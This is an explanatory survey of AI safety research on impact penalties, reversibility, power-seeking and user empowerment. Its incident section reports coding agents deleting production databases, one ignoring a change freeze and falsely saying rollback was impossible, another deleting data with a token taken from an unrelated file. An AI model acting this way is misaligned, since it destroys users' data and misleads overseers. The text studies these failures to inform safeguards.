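Limits on resource use matter most if agents with all sorts of goals tend to take resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of why they might. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's final score is the sum of its scores for the regions.

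In this model, a resource is anything that makes further actions available, so machines and techniques count as well as fuel. A cap on a list of materials would not cover the machines or techniques.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces something new and gives back whatever it borrowed. Building solar panels is one, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in B's region, and a cheap lunch there would supply resources that let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes something from B's region. The same is true if the agent does care about B's region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

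This result guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action that produces resources in B's region, and that action could be harmless. The case for expecting the agent to strip the region comes from an example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently destroys the bit, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

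Suppose B lives in a region of eight bits and can set them to any of 256 patterns. If the agent gives this region no weight, and there are at least eight 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns at least seven of B's bits, which leaves B at most two patterns. If the agent gives the region some weight, it burns B's bits or sets them to 1, leaving no more than one 0. This is no better for B if B wanted some other pattern.

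The model assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that readers may learn little from it about what a program with limited computing power would do. Thorstad criticises their work, among other theorems, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model is best read as a reason not to assume that an agent will leave B's resources alone just because its goal has nothing to do with B.

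Keeping its own options open could also help an agent achieve many goals, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this aim alongside acquiring resources. When A and B share a stock, both aims conflict with B's interests in the same way, because B can't use any unit that A holds in reserve.

### A penalty on changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose limiting change in general instead of the use of particular resources. Their agent maximises

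U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task and μR is a weighted penalty for impact, like the one in the vase experiments. The score has an upper limit that the agent can approach without much difficulty, so it can't justify ever larger changes by ever better results.

The baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. To give that world some probability, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The agent then compares what it expects if the signal arrives with what it would expect if the signal didn't. One version of the penalty is

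R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

Here V is a list of values for billions of facts about the world, and the maximum runs over all possible lists.

Suppose the only fact on the list is the number of units left in the shared stock, and only A takes any. Without A, ten units certainly remain. If A takes one unit, the probability that ten remain falls from 1 to 0, so R is 1. If A takes nine, R is also 1. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that keeps rising with impact, but a difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1. They mention that softer versions of the formula could also work. Recording only whether at least five units remain would give a penalty of 0 for taking one unit and 1 for taking nine, but someone would have to choose the threshold of five.

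Choosing which facts to include matters just as much. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example of an agent whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone alive would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by mass displaced.

The weight μ is also hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. They warn that the agent may jump straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose, for example, that A can do nothing (u = 0, R = 0), follow a careful plan (u = 0.5, R = 0.6), or follow a drastic plan (u = 1, R = 1). As the designer lowers μ, A does nothing until μ falls below 1, then switches to the drastic plan. No value of μ makes A choose the careful plan, because the drastic plan achieves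 more per unit of impact.

Low impacts can also add up to a high one. If ten agents each take one unit from the stock of ten, each removes one of B's possible sets of projects when compared with a full stock. Those separate impacts add up to ten sets, but together the agents remove 1,023. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a deliberate use of this effect, in which two agents aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off and the laser would miss anyway, so it counts its own output as having little impact.

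They also suggest remedying unwanted accumulation by making each agent indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, though they call this a patch. Indifference might stop agents from splitting a harmful plan between them, but it wouldn't protect the stock, because an agent that ignores the others would treat the stock as full.

### What it takes to undo a change

Forbidding irreversible changes would prevent permanent damage, but it may not avoid these problems. Whether a change is reversible depends on who would have to reverse it, with what resources, by when, and how closely they would have to restore the original state.

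If reversing a change meant putting every particle back, nothing would be reversible. Opening a door stirs the air and warms the hinge slightly, and closing it doesn't reverse either effect. Armstrong and Levinstein note that small differences in the arrangement of particles compound over time. They suggest grouping worlds into cells and treating worlds in the same cell as equivalent. A reversal then only has to return the world to its original cell. For a database, that might mean restoring the same records, even if they now occupy a different part of the disk.

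Choosing how coarse to make the cells requires a judgement about what matters to B. If the state includes the time, as it does in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 method, no state recurs and every action is irreversible. If the state leaves out who wrote a document, replacing B's handwritten letter with a typed copy counts as no change.

A ban on irreversible change forbids too much, because burning a litre of fuel and sending an email are both irreversible. It also allows reversible changes that greatly reduce another agent's options. Suppose A borrows nine of the ten units and returns them all a week later. This is reversible, but if B's projects were due that week, B could choose from only 11 possible sets of projects to complete, instead of 1,024.

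A change may also be easy for A to undo and impossible for B, as with the corridor door that only A can operate. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent can make drastic changes and still be able to reach its goals, because it has so many actions to choose from. So a limit based on what A can reverse protects B less as A becomes more powerful.

### Learning what an agent can reverse

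In the vase experiments, a program could calculate reachability exactly because the worlds were tiny. Researchers have also tried training programs to estimate it from experience. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to do a task and one to return the robot to where it started. The second policy also learns to estimate how well it could get back after any given action. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the program interrupts the task and starts the return. The researchers wanted to reduce how often a person has to put the robot back by hand.

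Like relative reachability, the estimate covers only what the agent itself can do. Its baseline is the starting state, so if returning to it includes putting objects back, the robot may undo whatever B did in the meantime.

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues found a way to estimate reversibility without training a return policy. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so the network learns to predict the order with certainty, and the program treats the change as irreversible. An open door comes before a shut one about as often as after it, so the network can't predict the order better than chance. The program can then steer an agent away from actions if the order of the observations before and after them is too predictable. In Sokoban, this discourages the agent from pushing boxes into corners.

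This idea is elegant because it needs no labels and no list of states. But it measures how often changes were reversed in the recorded behaviour, not whether anyone could reverse them. If nobody in the recordings ever shuts the door, opening it looks irreversible. The twenty switches that the electrician wired in a row cause the same problem, because B can always undo a long sequence of flips, but random behaviour almost never will. A clock visible in the picture could also make every change look irreversible, since the network could use it to tell the order.

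Software designers can often build in ways to reverse an agent's actions. *GoEX*, a 2024 proposal by Patil and colleagues for running software agents, pairs actions with ways to undo them, such as deleting a message after posting it. Where no undo exists, it limits the damage by restricting what the agent may do. Some of these reversals only compensate for an action. A refund doesn't make up for the week B spent without the money, and deleting a message doesn't make people forget what they read.

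### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, explained more precisely why irreversible changes deserve extra caution. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should give extra weight to choices that let them use what they learn.

Suppose building a road through a wood is worth 60 points. A survey due next year will show whether the wood contains a valuable plant. The intact wood is worth 100 points if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and waiting a year reduces the road's value to 55 points.

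- Building now is worth 60.
- Keeping the wood whatever the survey finds is worth ½ × 100 = 50 on average.
- Waiting for the survey and then choosing is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 55 = 77.5.

Someone who considers only the first two choices will build the road and give up 17.5 points. Without the survey, the best choice next year would be to build, which is worth 55 points, so being able to use the survey's result adds 22.5. Arrow and Fisher called this gain "quasi-option value".

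The example also shows that reversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the builders could remove the road next year and restore the wood. Assume that a road removed by then would have earned nothing. If restoration subtracts 5 points, building now is worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 95 = 77.5, the same as waiting. If it subtracts 20, building now is worth 70. If it subtracts 40 or more, nobody has a reason to restore the wood, even though they still could, and building now is worth 60 again.

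Building at once would be worth more than waiting if a year's delay reduced the value of the road to less than 20. Delay can also have irreversible effects, as when food spoils or a deadline passes, and a rule that only forbids irreversible actions doesn't prevent them.

The same reasoning supports the 2023 hackathon paper's advice to keep a person's options open while they are still learning what they want. But the calculation requires the probabilities, the values and the date of the survey. If A knew all of these for B, it wouldn't need a simple ban on irreversible changes.

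### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the application's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) gives similar, rounded figures. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could still reach the live data because Replit used the same database for development and for the running application.

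Recovery seemed impossible at first but then succeeded. Lemkin asked about a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version. In posts dated 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had assured him a rollback couldn't restore the database, and then that "the rollback did work". According to SaaStr, the false assurance came from the agent, which had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already described rollbacks that included database changes. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune reports whether every record came back.

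The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin nearly didn't reverse it. If he had believed the agent's false message and started again from nothing, he would have lost the data just as if no backup existed. The message could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, but a measure that counts the states B could reach would show almost no lasting loss whether or not he believed it.

According to the guide, the rollback discards all changes made after the saved version, including people's own edits. It can therefore undo B's work along with A's, as a robot can when it returns to its starting position.

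A second case occurred on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how a login failed while a coding agent, the Cursor tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume as the live database, so a single request deleted both in nine seconds.

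The most recent other backup was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway then recovered it, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer has all its data back.

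| | SaaStr, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reversed the deletion | Lemkin, the customer | Railway, the hosting company |
| Cost to the customer | Changes made since the saved version | A day or more of rebuilding bookings by hand |
| When | The day Lemkin reported the deletion | About three days later |
| How exactly | Recovery succeeded, with no published count of records | Complete, by Railway's account |

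PocketOS had its records back by Monday, but the rental businesses had needed them on Saturday. An option is worth much less to B if it returns after B needed it. A test that only checks whether the change was eventually reversed would miss this loss, because the restored database was almost the same as the original.

A cap on resource use wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because one request uses almost nothing. A ban on irreversible actions was already in place, at least in words. In a message Crane quotes, the agent cited a rule against running "destructive/irreversible" commands without a request from the user. It attributed the deletion to a guess that only the test environment would be affected. A model's account of why it did something is weak evidence of the actual cause, but the mistake is plausible. To obey such a rule, an agent has to predict what its action will do, and a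 wrong prediction can make a forbidden action look permitted.

Whether anyone could undo the deletion also depended on how the agent made it. Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Knowing only that the agent was "deleting a volume" would not have been enough to tell whether the action was reversible.

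Both companies responded by changing what their systems allow. Replit separated the development database from the live one, and Replit's *Data recovery* now offers customers on its Core plan seven days of history for restoring a live database. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the programming interface. These safeguards are more dependable than asking an agent to judge what is reversible, because they still work when the agent guesses wrong. However, Railway's delay takes an option away from customers who want their data deleted immediately.

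The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and a 48-hour window has closed. A 30-day window would cover the weekend, but Railway would have to store every deleted volume fifteen times as long.

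## Language-model assistants: estimating a user's options from text and code

The coding agents that deleted the two databases worked through text, reading files and error messages and issuing commands. Many people now use similar assistants to write programs, emails and reports, so this case is closer to everyday use than a grid or a pendulum. Here A is the assistant and B is the person using it.

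The state is the text that A and B are working on, such as a file, a web page or a conversation. There are too many possible states to list. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of only fifty tokens. Most are nonsense, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. B's policy is also unknown, because nobody has a table of probabilities for what a programmer will type next.

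### Writing only the predictable part

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains one wrong guess. The programmer accepts the block and then has to find and repair the mistake. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* proposes Empower, a method that trains an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer's next choice matters.

In the paper's model, A suggests a continuation of the program. B accepts or rejects it and adds some text, or declares the program finished. Let X be the next token B writes and Y the later text. B's effective empowerment is the information that X carries about Y, given the text so far:

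I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≤ H(X)

The inequality holds because H(X|Y) can't be negative. It leaves only H(X), which measures how hard B's next token is to predict. Calculating H(X) exactly would require B's policy, so the method uses a language model in its place. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the token that B goes on to write. The method takes one token x that B really wrote and looks up the probability π̂(x) that the language model gave it:

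estimated upper bound = −log₂ π̂(x)

A token that the model considered 50% likely gives 1 bit, and one that it considered 95% likely gives 0.07 bits.

A single token gives only a rough estimate. If B types a closing bracket 99 times in 100, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Even with a perfect language model, the estimate would be 0.01 bits each time B types the bracket and 6.6 bits the one time B doesn't, so it would usually be lower than the entropy, even though it is supposed to be an upper bound. The average over many samples can't be too low, but it can be much too high. If B always writes the same token and the model gives it a probability of 1/8, the estimate is 3 bits and the true entropy is 0.

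To create training examples, the program cuts a finished text at a random point. It then extends the continuation token by token as long as the language model gives the whole continuation a probability above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the designer picks. At η = 0.32, the probability must stay above 0.80. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The first four together have a probability of 0.82, and adding the fifth would lower it to 0.33. A therefore learns to suggest four tokens and leave the fifth to B.

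### Simulated and real programmers

The training data came from 4,138 programming problems on the competition site Codeforces. A language model wrote one attempted solution to each, so in these experiments a model stood in for the person as well as for the person's policy. The researchers tested three assistants on 554 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. A language model again acted as the programmer, adding up to ten tokens per turn for at most 50 turns.

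The paper compares Empower with the same assistants untrained, with and without a cap on suggestion length, and with versions trained to continue programs for a fixed or random number of tokens. For each pairing, the table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best baseline in the paper's detailed results.

| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: Empower | Best baseline | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower | Best baseline |
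|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. That is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the average improvement over the version trained on 20-token continuations is 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama one. Every baseline includes an assistant, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated programmers would have done better alone.

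The researchers also ran a study with 18 people, in which neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was in use. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was a model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
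|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

This is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence for stopping at unpredictable points in particular, because the suggestions were also about half as long. A comparison with an assistant trained to give equally short suggestions would have separated the two explanations. The study also used η = 4, which lets A write continuations to which the language model assigns a probability of only 1/16, making the assistant much bolder than the one in the simulations.

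The two experiments measured problems solved, preferences and accepted suggestions rather than B's options. The link between these measures and B's options depends on the assumption that B has little to decide about predictable text.

### Predictable choices that matter

Suppose B has to name a variable and is equally likely to pick any of eight names. The choice has an entropy of 3 bits, but the program runs the same way whichever name B picks. The upper bound leaves out the term H(X|Y), where Y is the later text. In a document that B can only add to, the later text always contains B's choice, so H(X|Y) is zero and every unpredictable token counts as influence even if the term is included. If Y were the program's behaviour instead, it would reveal nothing about the name, so H(X|Y) would be 3 bits and the information would be zero. But this would require working out what the program does,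 which is undecidable in general.

A predictable choice can also have large consequences. Suppose a program asks B whether to delete all bookings, and 95% of people in B's position answer yes. The answer decides whether the bookings still exist, but B's effective empowerment is at most 0.29 bits, even if Y includes everything that happens afterwards. B's potential empowerment would be 1 bit, because B could give either answer. A better language model wouldn't fix this, because the low score comes from using B's usual behaviour.

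An assistant trained with Empower would fill in the "yes", because the word's 0.07 bits are well below either threshold. B can still reject the suggestion, but the one person in twenty who wants to keep the bookings has to notice it first. This hardly matters in competition problems, where the program's only effect is to pass or fail some tests. A designer whose assistant has access to a company's data would need a separate rule about which commands A must never complete, and someone would have to judge the consequences of those commands.

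### How much an agent controls

The upper bound covers only B's next token. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much an action affects what happens many steps later. It aims to measure a language-model agent's capability without writing tasks for it, so it estimates the agent's own empowerment. To measure A's effect on B, researchers would have to apply the method to B's actions, with and without A.

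A program that counts distinct texts treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, even though they describe the same position. To address this, Song and colleagues use a pretrained text encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers and tends to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They then apply the contrastive method, in which a network learns to pick out the future that actually followed.

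The method's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values in text versions of a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. When a language model rephrased the descriptions, the method was off by 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting. Texts that look alike but describe different states, such as "payment approved" and "payment not approved", could be harder for the method than paraphrases, especially if the training data contain few examples of what follows each.

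Song and colleagues then compared four models released in 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four kinds of website, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site there was no relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

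In some exceptions to the average result, a model's estimated empowerment was high for reasons that didn't help it with its tasks. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the simulated Reddit for external websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. This raised its estimated empowerment, although the pages were useless for its tasks. In τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. In the retail tasks, where no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, this variety of messages gave the smaller models higher estimates than the largest one. The models did influence which error messages they received, but this kind of influence isn't desirable.

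The method was better at detecting a gain in access. In a modified version of the shop's administration site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do anything else. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The true amount of information can't be negative, so the approximation is off by roughly a tenth of a bit, but the difference between valid and invalid logins was statistically significant. The same method might detect a loss of access if A changed B's password.

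If B's score fell after B began using an assistant, B might have lost options or become worse at using them. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, an agent's empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the grid and the available moves stayed the same. Yang and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' work as the inspiration for measuring lost agency by falls in empowerment.

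### Effects outside the text

Both methods treat later text as the outcome, so they miss effects that don't appear in that text, including effects on bystanders. If A adds a line of code that emails B's customers, the program grows by one line, but the customers' reactions don't appear in it. An estimate for a web agent covers the pages the agent loads, but not changes to a database that no page displays.

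These estimates also leave out effects on B's mind. A programmer who lets A write every loop may be less able to write the next program alone, even if the current one is identical to what the programmer would have written. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions.

A modeller could include some of these effects by asking a language model to turn a description of the whole situation into a small world with a finite list of states, and then counting options exactly. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power needs such a world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models can write world models for nine simple games. It compared them with models written by hand, looking three steps ahead. Of 135 generated models,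 134 ran correctly, but only 28 matched the handwritten version exactly. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description had ruled out and produced a world of 101 states.

Some of the mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, since two people could also describe a situation at different levels of detail. But repeating an identical request often produced a different model, and for most of the language models, adding an irrelevant detail, the name of the country, changed the structure of the result. For a scenario in which a robot at a corporate dinner in Riyadh receives conflicting instructions about seating men and women together, Qwen 3.8 wrote a model with five final states and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one with two. If B could choose freely among the final states, B would have 2.32 bits of empowerment in Qwen's model and 1 bit in GPT's. Djaffal and colleagues did not calculate empowerment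 themselves, but they point out that such quantities describe the generated model rather than the situation.

### Rating conversations instead of counting options

Judging what happened to B in a conversation doesn't require a list of states. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

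A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the main ratings concern the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if the assistant confirms a delusion. The rating model also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted.

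| Rating | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions were actually distorted | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would miss only when the human chose "severe". Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models took part in the conversations and also rated them. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since they depend on users returning to the same conversation and describing what happened.

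This approach can detect harms that counting options would miss, such as the harm from the false message about rollbacks that Replit's agent gave Lemkin. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an assistant to draft a public comment on clearing a forest and submits a text that doesn't express their view. This person could still have written a different comment, so a count of their options wouldn't change.

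A person can also lose options without becoming situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues treat the loss of a skill as disempowering only if it affects how well people understand the world or act on their values. They also say that someone in prison can be empowered within that situation. If A locked B in a room, and B understood this and responded in line with B's values, B would have fewer options but would not be situationally disempowered. The ratings are therefore not an easier way to estimate how many options B has.

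They also lack a baseline. A transcript may show that an assistant encouraged a false belief, but not whether the user would have held it anyway. The same problem makes it hard to explain why moderate and severe ratings in user feedback data increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect changes in the assistant, in the people giving feedback or in how much they trusted the assistant.

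Another set of ratings gives a different impression because it measures who directed the work. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to rate 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 on a five-level scale, from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of them, the person led and the AI assisted. The AI worked with little or no human input in 18.2%. That share was 58.7% for making presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

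Health therefore looks fairly safe on this scale, but Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 5% of health conversations, well above the rate for software. Both results can be right, because a patient can direct a whole conversation and still leave with a false belief, while someone who lets an assistant format slides may lose nothing that matters to them. The scale itself needs better testing. Shao and colleagues checked each of their rating instructions on ten conversations and revised the instructions until agreement with human labels on those same conversations rose from 56% to 100%, which doesn't show how accurate the ratings are on new conversations.

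Asking users doesn't settle the matter. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that daily chatbot users often feel the chatbots have increased their agency, and that this feeling helps keep them using the chatbots. They may be right. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so approval is a poor guide to whether B has lost anything.

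Simulated users let researchers give every assistant the same requests, so differences between users can't explain differences in the results. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write the requests and grade the replies on six kinds of behaviour that support human agency. It found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values. However, simulated users include no real B whose later options anyone could check. Measuring A's effect on B would require an experiment that gives the assistant to some participants at random and later tests what all participants can do.
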